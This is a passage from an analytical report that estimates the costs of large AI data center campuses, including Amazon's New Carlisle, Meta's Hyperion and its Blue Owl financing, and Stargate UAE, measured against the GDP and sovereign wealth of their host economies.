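| New Carlisle, first phase: $11 billion | 1,037 MW | $10.6 million | $12.4 billion | $39.3 billion |
| New Carlisle, both phases: $26 billion | 1,925 MW | $13.5 million | $23.1 billion | $72.9 billion |

All four sums are close to Epoch AI's cost without hardware and far from its total, so Amazon probably left out the chips as well. This inference depends on the assumption about phases. If the $11 billion paid only for the seven buildings open in October 2025, it would come to $27.6 million per megawatt, too much for construction alone and too little for a complete cluster.

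It is also hard to tell whether some electricity spending belongs in a cluster's capital cost. In Indiana, Amazon agreed to fund and build the grid infrastructure its expansion needs, according to Data Center Frontier's *AWS Scales AI Infrastructure Across Data Centers, Power, and Networks*. Epoch AI's price includes substations, so it should cover part of that work. In Wisconsin, Microsoft will pay for new power infrastructure through its electricity rates, so that spending is a running cost rather than a capital cost.

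### Whether Amazon's own chips make the cluster cheaper

Epoch AI's flat hardware price of $26 billion per gigawatt could be too high for New Carlisle, because Amazon does not pay Nvidia's profit margin on a chip it designed itself.

The saving applies to only part of the hardware, because Amazon still has to buy memory, network equipment and racks. Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that processors made up 44% of the price of a Vera Rubin rack. If designing its own processors halved their cost, and they made up the same share of a Trainium rack, Amazon would save 22% on hardware and 15% on the whole site. It would also have to pay its chip designers, but it can spread that expense over every site that uses Trainium.

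The 12% gap between Vera Rubin and the cheapest option in Bernstein's October range suggests a similar discount. That would lower New Carlisle's cost to about $35 billion, or 0.10% of GDP. But after conversion, even that option costs $39–44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, slightly more than Epoch AI's $38 billion. If Trainium costs about as much as the cheaper chips in Bernstein's range, Epoch AI's price is not too high.

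The strongest reason to expect a larger discount is that New Carlisle's estimated cost is high for the computing it provides. At Epoch AI's prices, it cost about $48,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $31,000 at Fairwater, and Amazon would have little reason to design its own chips if they made computing 50% more expensive. To match Fairwater's cost per H100-equivalent, New Carlisle would have to cost only $26 billion, or 0.08% of GDP, which would mean Amazon got the hardware for half of Epoch AI's price.

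However, Amazon began building in 2024, when the obvious alternative was the H100. The New York Times' *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* reports that Trainium2 is simpler and less powerful than Nvidia's latest chips, but that Amazon believed it could fit twice as many into each data center and get more computing from the same electricity. Epoch AI's figures narrowly support this when the comparison is with the H100. New Carlisle's first 16 buildings provide about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 720 for the original H100 cluster at Colossus 1. Fairwater's Blackwell chips provide about 1,200. Choosing Trainium2 in 2024 could therefore have been reasonable even without a large discount. Peak 8-bit speed is only one measure of a chip, and Amazon may also have valued a supply that did not depend on Nvidia.

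For the existing site, $26 billion is best treated as a lower limit, and $35–39 billion (0.10–0.12% of GDP) is more likely. The projection for 2028 is harder to judge. Epoch AI assumes that the last 14 buildings will use Trainium3, at about $36,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $16,000 for Fairwater's nine additional buildings. Even if Amazon's processors were free, its cost per H100-equivalent would still be higher. Amazon may install a newer chip by then, which would change the site's computing capacity much more than its cost. With the same 12% discount, the completed campus would cost $64 billion, or 0.19% of GDP, instead of $73 billion.

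## Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana and its disclosed financing

Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the largest data center campus Meta has planned. None of it is operating yet. Epoch AI expects the first phase to open in early 2028 at a cost of $61.8 billion, or **0.19% of US GDP**. The published construction budget suggests a higher total of $69–76 billion. If Meta expands the campus to 5 GW, as it says it will, the cost would be around $200 billion, or **0.6% of GDP**.

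### Five figures for one campus

In December 2024, Meta first put the cost at $10 billion. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Optimized* describes a campus with 4 million square feet of floor space on 2,250 acres, with construction continuing through 2030. According to Tom's Hardware, Meta said the campus would deliver more than 2 GW. At 2 GW, $10 billion is $5 billion per gigawatt, half of what older cloud facilities cost without their chips. That was too low even for the buildings, so part of the later increase corrected the estimate rather than reflecting a larger project.

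In October 2025 Meta and Blue Owl Capital, which co-owns the buildings at Abilene, formed a joint venture to develop the campus for about $27 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) says the money is for buildings and "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure", and does not list chips.

President Trump had already mentioned $50 billion at a Cabinet meeting that August, while holding up a picture of the campus laid over Manhattan that he said Mark Zuckerberg had given him (Goldman, 2026, *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*, Fortune). Meta did not announce a similar figure until July 2026. In Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, the company commits "more than $50 billion" to a campus with nearly 10 million square feet and 5 GW of IT capacity.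 Another of the agency's pages is headlined "Meta Commits an Additional $50 Billion", which would make the total higher. But the state's economic development secretary called the increase fivefold, so $50 billion is probably the total.

Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1,632 MW of IT power in the first quarter of 2028. At the usual price it applies of $37.9 billion per gigawatt, including chips, the total is about $62 billion. Crews began clearing the land in December 2024, so spending would average about $20 billion a year over three years, or 0.06% of US GDP annually.

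The largest figure, over $200 billion, comes from press reports in 2026.

| Figure | Date | Who gave it | What it covers | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | December 2024 | Meta | Original campus, over 2 GW | 0.03% |
| $27 billion | October 2025 | Meta and Blue Owl | Buildings, power, cooling and connectivity, no chips | 0.08% |
| $50 billion or more | August 2025, July 2026 | Trump, then Meta | Campus of 5 GW, probably without chips | 0.15% |
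| $61.8 billion | September 2026 | Epoch AI | First phase of 1,632 MW, with chips | 0.19% |
| Over $200 billion | 2026 | An unnamed person, through Bloomberg | Whole campus, probably with chips | Over 0.60% |

### Where the $200 billion comes from

The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the most expensive* puts the projected cost of the campus at more than $200 billion but does not name a source. Chowdhry, summarizing a Bloomberg feature in *Meta*, reports that Bloomberg got the figure from one anonymous source, "a person familiar with the matter", who expected Meta to spend that much on what Chowdhry calls the "broader initiative". The figure may therefore include more than the cluster.

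Meta has neither confirmed nor denied the $200 billion figure. Both articles give about 500 permanent jobs, a number Meta raised to 1,000 in July, so they were probably published before that change. The July announcement's figure of "more than $50 billion" is technically compatible with $200 billion.

The number is plausible for a campus of that size. 5 GW of IT power would cost $190 billion at Epoch AI's price, or $240 billion at the $48 billion per gigawatt of a Vera Rubin site. $50 billion for 5 GW is $10 billion per gigawatt, less than half the price of the hardware alone. The two figures are compatible if Meta's excludes the chips and Bloomberg's includes them. These calculations don't confirm Bloomberg's number, because its source may have done the same multiplication rather than seen an internal budget.

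Meta could also afford the $200 billion. Spread over the six years from 2025 through 2030, it comes to about $33 billion a year, or 0.10% of GDP. That annual amount is about a quarter of the $125–145 billion that Meta planned in the spring to invest in 2026, according to The Next Web.

### How the Blue Owl venture works

Meta began the project with its own money and brought in partners ten months later. Meta (2025) announced the joint venture on 21 October. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Each side pays its share of the $27 billion, which comes to $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta.

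To start the venture, Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings. The funds paid in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion from the venture, according to Fierce Network's *Investment firm to take 80% stake in Meta's Hyperion data center*. These sums give a rough idea of how much Meta had already spent. If $7 billion was a fair price for 80%, the whole venture was worth

$7 billion / 0.8 = $8.75 billion

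after the payment to Meta. Of that, $4 billion was the remaining cash, so the land and unfinished buildings were worth about $4.75 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of the current cost is still zero, because it counts only computing capacity in operation.

The funds borrowed part of their contribution by selling bonds privately to PIMCO, a large bond investor, and several others, according to TelecomTV's *Meta Announces Joint Venture with Funds Managed by Blue Owl Capital*. The Next Web reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, that Morgan Stanley arranged the sale, and that a special-purpose company called Beignet holds the funds' 80% stake. Bloomberg headlines from the time put the deal at $29 billion or $30 billion. The companies' $27 billion figure covers only development costs, and the financing may have been larger because borrowers usually owe interest before the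 first rent arrives.

Meta owns one-fifth of the campus. It manages the construction, will look after the property, and will rent every building once it is finished. The leases run for four years, with options to extend.

The arrangement lets Meta keep most of the debt off its balance sheet, because four years of rent is a much smaller commitment than, for example, Oracle's 15-year lease at Abilene. The campus costs the same whoever owns it, so the financing does not change its cost as a share of GDP, but Meta's capital spending will include only part of that cost.

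### What Meta promises if it leaves

The lease runs for four years, which is short for buildings that last about 20. If the yearly rent is 13% of the development cost, the rate in Epoch AI's model of annual costs, Meta would pay about $3.5 billion a year, or $14 billion over four years. That is about half of what the campus cost to develop. If Meta then left, the owners and bondholders would need another tenant for a campus of about 2 GW in rural Louisiana.

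To make that risk acceptable, Meta gave the venture a residual-value guarantee. This is a promise to cover a shortfall, up to a cap, if the campus is worth less than an agreed sum when a lease ends. In its simplest form, the payment is

payment = the smaller of (agreed value − current value) and the cap

and it is zero if the campus is worth at least the agreed value. The example below uses invented numbers, with an agreed value of $20 billion and a cap of $12 billion.

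| Value of the campus when Meta leaves | Shortfall | Meta pays | Loss for the investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 billion | None | Nothing | None |
| $14 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | None |
| $4 billion | $16 billion | $12 billion | $4 billion |

Meta owes money under the guarantee only if it ends a lease or lets it expire and certain other conditions are met. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, which is the length of four leases if each extension also lasts four years. At $3.5 billion a year, rent over that period would total $56 billion, about twice the development cost, so the investors should need little protection after that.

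The guarantee also means that Meta has not passed all the risk to Blue Owl. Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing collapsed, which is also when the campus would be worth least and Meta's payment would be largest. Nvidia has offered broadly similar support on a larger scale, promising up to $105 billion in guarantees for a campus in Ohio, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

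Chips do not fit well into such an arrangement. They last four to six years, so Meta would need about three sets during the 16-year guarantee, and lenders could not rely on old chips to keep their value. Buying the chips itself also gives Meta more freedom to choose its hardware. The companies did not give these reasons, but the reasons would explain the term "long-lived" in the description of the $27 billion. Epoch AI lists Meta as the owner of the chips.

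### What the buildings and power equipment cost per gigawatt

The $27 billion has a specific description, unlike the sums that Microsoft and Amazon announced, and investors committed money based on that description. *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta to Develop Hyperion* (2025), from Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, gives the same scope: several data center buildings and their power, cooling and connectivity infrastructure. Hyperion is therefore a good benchmark for the cost of everything except the computing hardware.

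It is still uncertain how many gigawatts the money buys. Epoch AI cites research by the rating agency S&P Global on a 2.064 GW campus, but estimates the first phase's IT power at 1.632 GW. The grid operator's plans include substations for a 1.8 GW load at the site. That load would support 1.632 GW of IT power at an overhead ratio of 1.1, which is lower than the 1.2 that Epoch AI usually assumes for companies like Meta. At 1.2, it would support 1.5 GW.

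| Basis | Cost per GW, without computing hardware |
|---|---|
| $27 billion for 2,064 MW | $13.1 billion |
| $27 billion for 1,632 MW | $16.5 billion |
| $27 billion for 1,500 MW | $18.0 billion |
| Epoch AI's general price | $12 billion |
| Cushman & Wakefield's North American average | $17.6 billion |
| Joint venture's budget at Abilene | $18.2 billion |

Hyperion costs more than Epoch AI's general price under all three assumptions. The middle figure, $16.5 billion, is 38% above that price and is the best one to compare with it because it uses Epoch AI's own estimate of IT power. The $13.1 billion figure would be right only if the campus had 2,064 MW of IT power, which is more than a 1.8 GW grid connection can supply.

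The budgets for Hyperion and Abilene may both include reserves or interest that Epoch AI does not count. But the two projects have different developers and are in different states, and both budgets are close to Cushman & Wakefield's average. For new sites, $16–18 billion per gigawatt is a better estimate than $12 billion.

The full cost of the first phase includes hardware, which costs $42 billion for 1,632 MW at Epoch AI's price of $26 billion per gigawatt. The price is likely to be higher, because Epoch AI projects about 2,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, twice as many as at sites with Blackwell chips. Meta would need Vera Rubin or newer chips to reach that density. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the hardware would cost $49 billion.

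| Who pays | For what | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl's funds and their bondholders | 80% of the development cost | $21.6 billion | 0.07% |
| Meta, as part-owner | 20% of the development cost | $5.4 billion | 0.02% |
| Meta, as tenant | Chips, servers and network | $42–49 billion | 0.13–0.15% |
| Total | First phase | $69–76 billion | 0.21–0.23% |

Meta would therefore pay directly for about 70% of the first phase, even though it owns only a fifth of the buildings. As at Abilene, the companies will probably spend closer to the higher total than to Epoch AI's estimate.

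Louisiana lowers Meta's hardware costs by exempting new data centers from sales tax for 20 years, according to *Meta’s AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion* (Lake, 2026). The exemption covers servers, chillers and electrical equipment, although Meta still pays a 1% local sales tax on its purchases. Floodlight's *How Louisiana Sen. Jay Morris mixed Meta's mega-deal with his own real* (2026) puts the value of the tax breaks at an estimated $3.3 billion, about 5% of Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase.

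### Whether the campus will reach 5 GW

Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Hyperion would eventually reach 5 GW, and Bloomberg (2025) reported that Meta planned to expand the Richland Parish site from 2 GW to that size. In its September 2026 entry, Epoch AI quotes Meta's claim but finds no concrete evidence that the site, in the community of Holly Ridge, will reach 5 GW by itself. "Hyperion" could have meant a cluster spread over several sites.

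Meta's July 2026 announcement removes that ambiguity, because it assigns the 5 GW to the Richland Parish campus. The rest of the plan has grown as well:

| | Original plan | Expanded plan | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Over 2 GW | 5 GW | About 2.5 times |
| Floor space | 4 million square feet | Nearly 10 million | About 2.5 times |
| Land | 2,250 acres | Over 3,650 acres | 1.6 times |
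| Gas plants for the site | 3 (2.3 GW) | 10 (7.5 GW) | 3.3 times by capacity |
| Construction workers at the peak | 5,000 | 7,500 | 1.5 times |

Capacity and floor space grew in the same proportion, which suggests that Meta intends to fill the new buildings about as densely as the old ones. The land area grew by a smaller proportion, but the original site was nearly five miles long and had unused space.

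Meta and Entergy, the local utility, also acted before the announcement. Meta bought roughly 1,400 acres next to the original site in late 2025, according to people Goldman interviewed. When Fortune visited, workers and heavy equipment were already on the new land. In February 2026, Entergy bought hundreds of acres for a gas plant to supply the data center, Floodlight reports. In March, Meta agreed to fund seven more gas plants totaling 5.2 GW, according to E&E News' *Meta plans 7 new gas plants to power massive Louisiana data center*.

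The power agreement is the strongest evidence that Meta expects to expand the campus. The first three plants already have more capacity than the 1.8 GW load planned for the first phase, so Meta would otherwise have little reason to pay for another 5.2 GW. The campus may not use the full 7.5 GW, however. The Next Web assigns 5 GW to computing and 2.5 GW to cooling and other support, which would make total power 1.5 times computing power, an unusually high ratio for a company like Meta. Some of the capacity is more likely a reserve. Epoch AI already assumes that the first three plants will have a backup role.

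Epoch AI's doubts are still reasonable for its purpose of recording what companies are physically building. Its latest satellite images of Hyperion, from April 2026, show two buildings with finished roofs and two more with roofs in progress. The grid plans Epoch AI cites cover only 1.8 GW. Companies can also abandon planned expansions, as OpenAI and Oracle did at Abilene.

Even the first phase could take longer than Epoch AI expects. Epoch assumes that all 1,632 MW will be running on 1 January 2028, but Chowdhry reports that Meta has pledged only partial operations that year. The Next Web gives 2030 for the campus.

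The first-phase cost of 0.19–0.23% of GDP is therefore the best-supported share, because the buildings are under construction and most of the uncertainty is about chip prices. The $10 billion and $50 billion figures are too low for a complete cluster of any size Meta has planned here. At the venture's construction cost of $13.1–16.5 billion per gigawatt and a hardware price of $26–30 billion per gigawatt, the full 5 GW would cost $195–233 billion, or 0.59–0.70% of GDP. This range supports Bloomberg's figure as the cost of the full plan. If Meta finished at the end of 2030 and current-dollar GDP grew 5% a year until then, $200 billion would be about 0.5% of GDP.

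### Ten gas plants

None of these totals includes the gas plants, except possibly the $200 billion figure. Entergy is building the plants, and their costs are only partly public.

Louisiana regulators approved the first three gas plants in August 2025, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW, according to Insurance Journal's *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta’s Biggest Data Center* (2025). Fortune (2025) puts their cost at $3 billion, or about $1,300 per kilowatt. Meta declined to say what the other seven would cost, Tom's Hardware reports. Their 5.2 GW would cost about $7 billion at the same price per kilowatt, or $13 billion at the $2,500 per kilowatt that Goldman Sachs assumes for new capacity. All ten plants would therefore cost **$10–16 billion, or 0.03–0.05% of GDP**, which is 5–8% of the cost of a $200 billion campus. That does not include 240 miles of transmission lines,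 three large batteries, more output from the Waterford 3 nuclear plant, or the 2.5 GW of renewable energy that Meta has promised to help fund.

Fortune (2026) reports that Meta will pay for all ten plants, which would raise Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%. Phillip May, Entergy's Louisiana chief executive, says more precisely that Meta will pay the full cost of the infrastructure its data center needs during a 20-year service agreement. The plants are therefore a running cost for Meta rather than a capital cost, as with Microsoft's electricity payments in Wisconsin.

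Consumer and environmental groups doubt that Meta's payments will cover all the costs. Their lawyers at Earthjustice asked the state's regulators in January 2026 to investigate the Blue Owl financing, and the regulators declined in February. According to CNA's *Meta expands Louisiana data center to 5 gigawatts, investment crosses $50 billion*, Earthjustice is concerned that Meta could leave before Entergy has recovered its investment, and that other customers would then have to pay the rest.

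Whether that could happen depends mostly on the terms of the electricity contract. If Meta must pay for 20 years even after it gives up the buildings, the four-year leases make little difference to other customers. If Meta can end the contract early, the residual-value guarantee will not help those customers, because that money goes to the joint venture, not to Entergy. In June, Governor Jeff Landry ordered his economic development agency to draft rules protecting consumers from the cost of new power plants.

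## Gulf campuses measured against the GDP of their host countries

At Epoch AI's price, a cluster with one gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion. That is 0.11% of GDP in the United States but 5.7% in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose economy is one-fiftieth the size. The UAE is building a cluster of about that size, Stargate UAE, as the first part of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The whole campus would cost about 23% of the country's GDP, a far higher share than any American project. But foreign companies may pay for much of it, and the Gulf states can also draw on savings, which GDP does not measure.

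### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1 GW data center within a 5 GW campus, and a G42-led consortium with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, an Emirati AI company, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

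The 1 GW part is Stargate UAE, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate programme outside the United States. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) names G42's Khazna Data Centers as the developer and OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia as participants. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with other companies, including Google and Microsoft.

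Crews began clearing land in June 2025, and two buildings were partly finished by mid-November. In February 2026 the contractor, ALEC, said that it had erected the structures for the first 200 MW and that mechanical and electrical work was well underway (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington announced that the first chips had arrived and that the 200 MW would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed no computing capacity in operation, but it expects both buildings to start running in December.

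Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave a higher figure for the first phase, 500 MW by the end of the year. Two buildings with 100 MW of IT power each would need only about 280 MW of facility power even at an overhead ratio of 1.4, so the officials may have counted other buildings. The 200 MW figure is better supported because the contractor, the ambassador and Reuters all use it.

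The next table separates what exists from what the United States has licensed and what the partners have announced. The licence dates from November 2025, when the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Those chips and their share of network equipment need about 80 MW of IT power.

| Stage | IT power | Cost | Share of UAE GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
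| In operation, 23 November 2026 | 0 MW | – | – |
| Chips licensed to G42 in November 2025 | About 80 MW | $3.0 billion | 0.5% |
| First two buildings | 200 MW | $7.6 billion | 1.1% |
| Stargate UAE (projected for January 2028) | 1,000 MW | $37.9 billion | 5.7% |
| Whole campus (announced) | 5 GW, type unspecified | $150–190 billion | 23–29% |

When its first two buildings open, the UAE's cluster will have cost more than 1% of the country's GDP. The same amount would be 0.02% of US GDP.

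### How the war affects the plan

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

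Emirati officials responded by reviewing the design. Four of Reuters' sources said the project will probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). Officials are considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. Other likely measures include air defences, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power. The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect costs or dates.

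If officials spread the project out, the 23% of GDP will no longer be the cost of a single cluster. The largest cluster would then be Stargate UAE, at 5.7% of GDP, and the other 4 GW would be split among several smaller ones. Protection would raise the cost of the buildings but not the chips. Epoch AI allows $12 billion for everything except hardware in a one-gigawatt cluster, so each 10% increase in that amount would add $1.2 billion, or 0.2% of UAE GDP.

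The war has not clearly delayed the first 200 MW. In October 2025 that capacity was due in 2026, and in November 2026 it still was, with only weeks left in the year. The January 2028 date for the full gigawatt is much less certain. Epoch AI's latest satellite image, taken in November 2025, three months before the war, shows no clear work on any building beyond the first two. Epoch AI's projection assumes that construction of eight more began over the following months and that each takes about a year and a half. If builders waited until January 2027 to start them, the full gigawatt would not be ready before the middle of 2028.

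Export licences could delay the cluster further. Nvidia's advanced chips need American permission to enter the UAE, and Epoch AI notes that reported agreements seem to let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of the latest chips a year. The first two buildings would use about one year's allowance, since their projected 253,000 H100-equivalents correspond to about 100,000 Blackwell chips. The remaining 800 MW has room for about 230,000 Vera Rubin chips, so the whole cluster would use more than three years of allowances. If the first allowance was for 2026, the last chips would arrive in 2029. Oracle or another American company might get additional licences, and the schedule would then depend on construction again.

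### One gigawatt in four economies

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the UAE's GDP for 2026 at $661 billion. For one gigawatt of IT power, the cost share is

$38 billion / $661 billion = 5.7%

For the campus, the safer assumption is that the announced 5 GW is facility power, which costs about $30 billion per gigawatt:

5 × $30 billion / $661 billion = 22.7%

If the 5 GW is IT power instead, the campus would cost $190 billion, or 29% of GDP. It is also unclear whether Stargate UAE's 1 GW is IT or facility power. Reuters calls it a $30 billion cluster, which matches Epoch AI's price per gigawatt of facility power and would lower the share to 4.5%. Vera Rubin chips, at $48 billion per gigawatt of IT power, would raise the share to 7.3%.

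Spending on Stargate UAE would average about $15 billion a year, or 2.2% of the UAE's GDP, from the first land clearing in June 2025 to January 2028.

The table applies the same two prices to the IMF's 2026 GDP figures for Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and to US GDP of $33.06 trillion.

| Country | GDP | 1 GW of IT power, $38 billion | Equivalent time | 5 GW of facility power, $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
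| UAE | $661 billion | 5.7% | 21 days of output | 23% |
| Saudi Arabia | $1,343 billion | 2.8% | 10 days | 11% |
| Qatar | $203 billion | 19% | 68 days | 74% |
| United States | $33,060 billion | 0.11% | 10 hours | 0.45% |

An American cluster would have to cost $1.9 trillion to weigh as much on US GDP as one gigawatt does on the UAE's.

Part of the contrast comes from the size of the economy used for comparison. At about $200 billion, the full Hyperion plan is 0.6% of US GDP but more than half of Louisiana's annual output, which does not mean Louisiana is paying for it. The UAE's share does not by itself show how much the country is paying either, although a national government has more ways to contribute than a state does.

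The Gulf figures are also less stable than the American one because they depend on oil. *IMF cuts 2026 growth forecasts for Gulf economies* (The National, 2026) reports that the IMF expects output to shrink in 2026 by 3.9% in the UAE, 3.3% in Saudi Arabia and 15.6% in Qatar. The main cause is the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Gulf. But the war has also made oil more expensive, which supports GDP in current dollars. By that measure, Saudi Arabia's GDP is about 5% higher than the World Bank's figure for 2025, even though the country is producing less.

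The shares could therefore change even if the clusters did not. If the UAE's current-dollar GDP were 10% lower, one gigawatt would cost 6.4% of it. If GDP grew by the 7.7% that the IMF forecasts for 2027, with prices unchanged, the share would fall to 5.3%. EnterpriseAM's *IMF slashes MENA growth as Hormuz closure disrupts oil and shipping* (2026) explains that the forecast assumes the Strait of Hormuz will begin to reopen to ships in March 2027 and be almost back to normal by October, though the IMF does not intend this as a prediction about the war.

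### Plans in Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's main AI builder is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up in May 2025. Humain said that year that it planned a national total of about 1.9 GW of data center capacity by 2030 and about 6 GW by 2034, spread across several sites. Its plans for single sites included Project Halo, a 2 GW cluster with the video-model developer Luma AI, and a 500 MW data center for xAI.

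The costs below use $30–38 billion per gigawatt because it is unclear which kind of gigawatt the announcements refer to. The licence is the exception, because its power can be calculated from the number of chips.

| Plan, as of late 2025 | Status | Capacity | Cost | Share of Saudi GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Humain | Licensed | About 80 MW | $3.0 billion | 0.2% |
| Data center for xAI | Announced | 500 MW | $15–19 billion | 1.1–1.4% |
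| Project Halo | Announced | 2 GW | $60–76 billion | 4.5–5.7% |
| All Humain sites by 2030 | Announced | 1.9 GW | $57–72 billion | 4.2–5.4% |
| All Humain sites by 2034 | Announced | 6 GW | $180–228 billion | 13–17% |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added. Project Halo is slightly larger than Humain's target for 2030, which suggests that most of Halo would come after that year. The licence is the same size as G42's and covers about 4% of the capacity planned for 2030. All of these plans date from before the war, and Saudi Arabia has since become a target too. The National reported in October 2026 that the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran, had stepped up their attacks on the kingdom.

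Qatar's best-known plan is smaller. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield to invest in AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. That is about 10% of Qatar's GDP, but at the prices above it would build a cluster of only 530–670 MW, even if the partners spent it all on one site.

Arab News' *From war shock to comeback*, citing the IMF, reports that the three countries together announced about $120 billion of AI investment in 2025, more than 5% of their combined GDP. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for a little over 3 GW.

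### Who owns the chips, and where the money goes

Hardware makes up about $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt cluster. If G42 buys the chips for Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI thinks likely, an Emirati company will pay for nearly everything. If Oracle buys them, as it did at Abilene, the Emirati side will pay for only the land, buildings, and electrical and cooling equipment. That would cost the UAE about $12 billion, or 1.8% of GDP instead of 5.7%. Borrowing from foreign banks would postpone some of the cost.

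Most of the money leaves the country in either case. The UAE does not make AI chips, so the $26 billion of imported hardware adds nothing to its GDP. It also imports some of the cooling and electrical equipment. If half of the remaining $12 billion went to local builders and suppliers, construction would add $6 billion to UAE GDP over two and a half years, equal to 0.9% of one year's output.

The cluster could add more to GDP once it runs. GDP counts production where it takes place, so computing that Abu Dhabi sells to foreign customers would count toward the UAE's output even if Oracle owned the machines. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power has to earn about $8.5 billion a year, or 1.3% of UAE GDP, to cover its costs. Some of that revenue would pay for imported parts and services, and a foreign owner's profit would leave the country. Jihad Azour, who directs the IMF's Middle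 East and Central Asia department, told Arab News that AI investments could add up to 0.5% of GDP a year to growth in the Gulf if countries make them well.

The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for access to American chips, according to The Straits Times. The ambassador quoted by Khaleej Times spoke of $1.4 trillion in commitments to the United States over the next decade, for energy and manufacturing as well as AI. That averages $140 billion a year, almost the price of the whole Abu Dhabi campus. The cost share calculated for a cluster in either country can therefore include money from the other.

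### Measuring the cost against sovereign wealth

Gulf governments have saved much of their past oil and gas income in sovereign wealth funds. These savings are a useful second denominator because they are a stock, like the cost of a cluster. Dividing the cost by the savings shows what share of them a cluster would use up.

The asset figures below are rounded and date from before the war. The UAE figure is the sum of two Abu Dhabi funds, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (about $1.1 trillion) and Mubadala (about $330 billion). The Authority does not publish its total, so its figure is an outside estimate, as is Qatar's.

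| Country | Fund assets | Assets relative to GDP | 1 GW of IT power | 5 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $1.4 trillion | 2.2 times | 3% | 10% |
| Saudi Arabia | About $0.9 trillion | 0.7 times | 4% | 16% |
| Qatar | About $0.5 trillion | 2.6 times | 7% | 29% |

By this measure a cluster is a heavier burden for Saudi Arabia than for the UAE, whereas by GDP it is heavier for the UAE. The difference is probably larger in practice, because the Public Investment Fund has put most of its money into Saudi companies and construction projects that it could not sell quickly. The two Abu Dhabi funds could pay for Stargate UAE with about 2.6% of their assets, but they might not want to, since the chips would lose most of their value within six years.

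The war has made it harder to pay for clusters out of current income. EnterpriseAM's *IMF sees GCC's non-oil economy shrinking 0.8% this year as war spreads* (2026) reports that the combined budget deficit of the six Gulf monarchies will grow from 0.8% of GDP in 2025 to 2.3% in 2026. The UAE's current account surplus, roughly what the country earns from abroad minus what it spends there, will fall from 13.3% of GDP to 4.8%. At the 2026 GDP figure, 4.8% is about $32 billion, less than the price of a one-gigawatt cluster. Importing $26 billion of hardware between mid-2025 and January 2028 would cost about $10 billion a year, nearly a third of that surplus. The IMF still considers the UAE's and Saudi Arabia's financial reserves sizable, according to Arab News, so both governments must decide how much to spend on AI while they also pay for repairs and defence.

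### What the host country risks

The host's size matters most clearly for electricity, whoever owns the chips. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). For a load of 5 GW, that implies a current national demand of about 20 GW. Stargate UAE alone would add about 5% to that demand. The country needs power plants and lines for the campus before the computers can run, and if the customers left, it would have to find another use for the plants and lines. Louisiana faces a similar risk with the ten gas plants for Hyperion.

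Land is a smaller issue, since the original site would cover 26 square kilometres, more than seven times the area of Abilene but only about 0.03% of the UAE. Its location matters more than its size because a single campus next to an air base puts tens of billions of dollars of equipment within a few kilometres of a military target. Spreading the buildings out would reduce that risk but require more substations and longer connections between sites.

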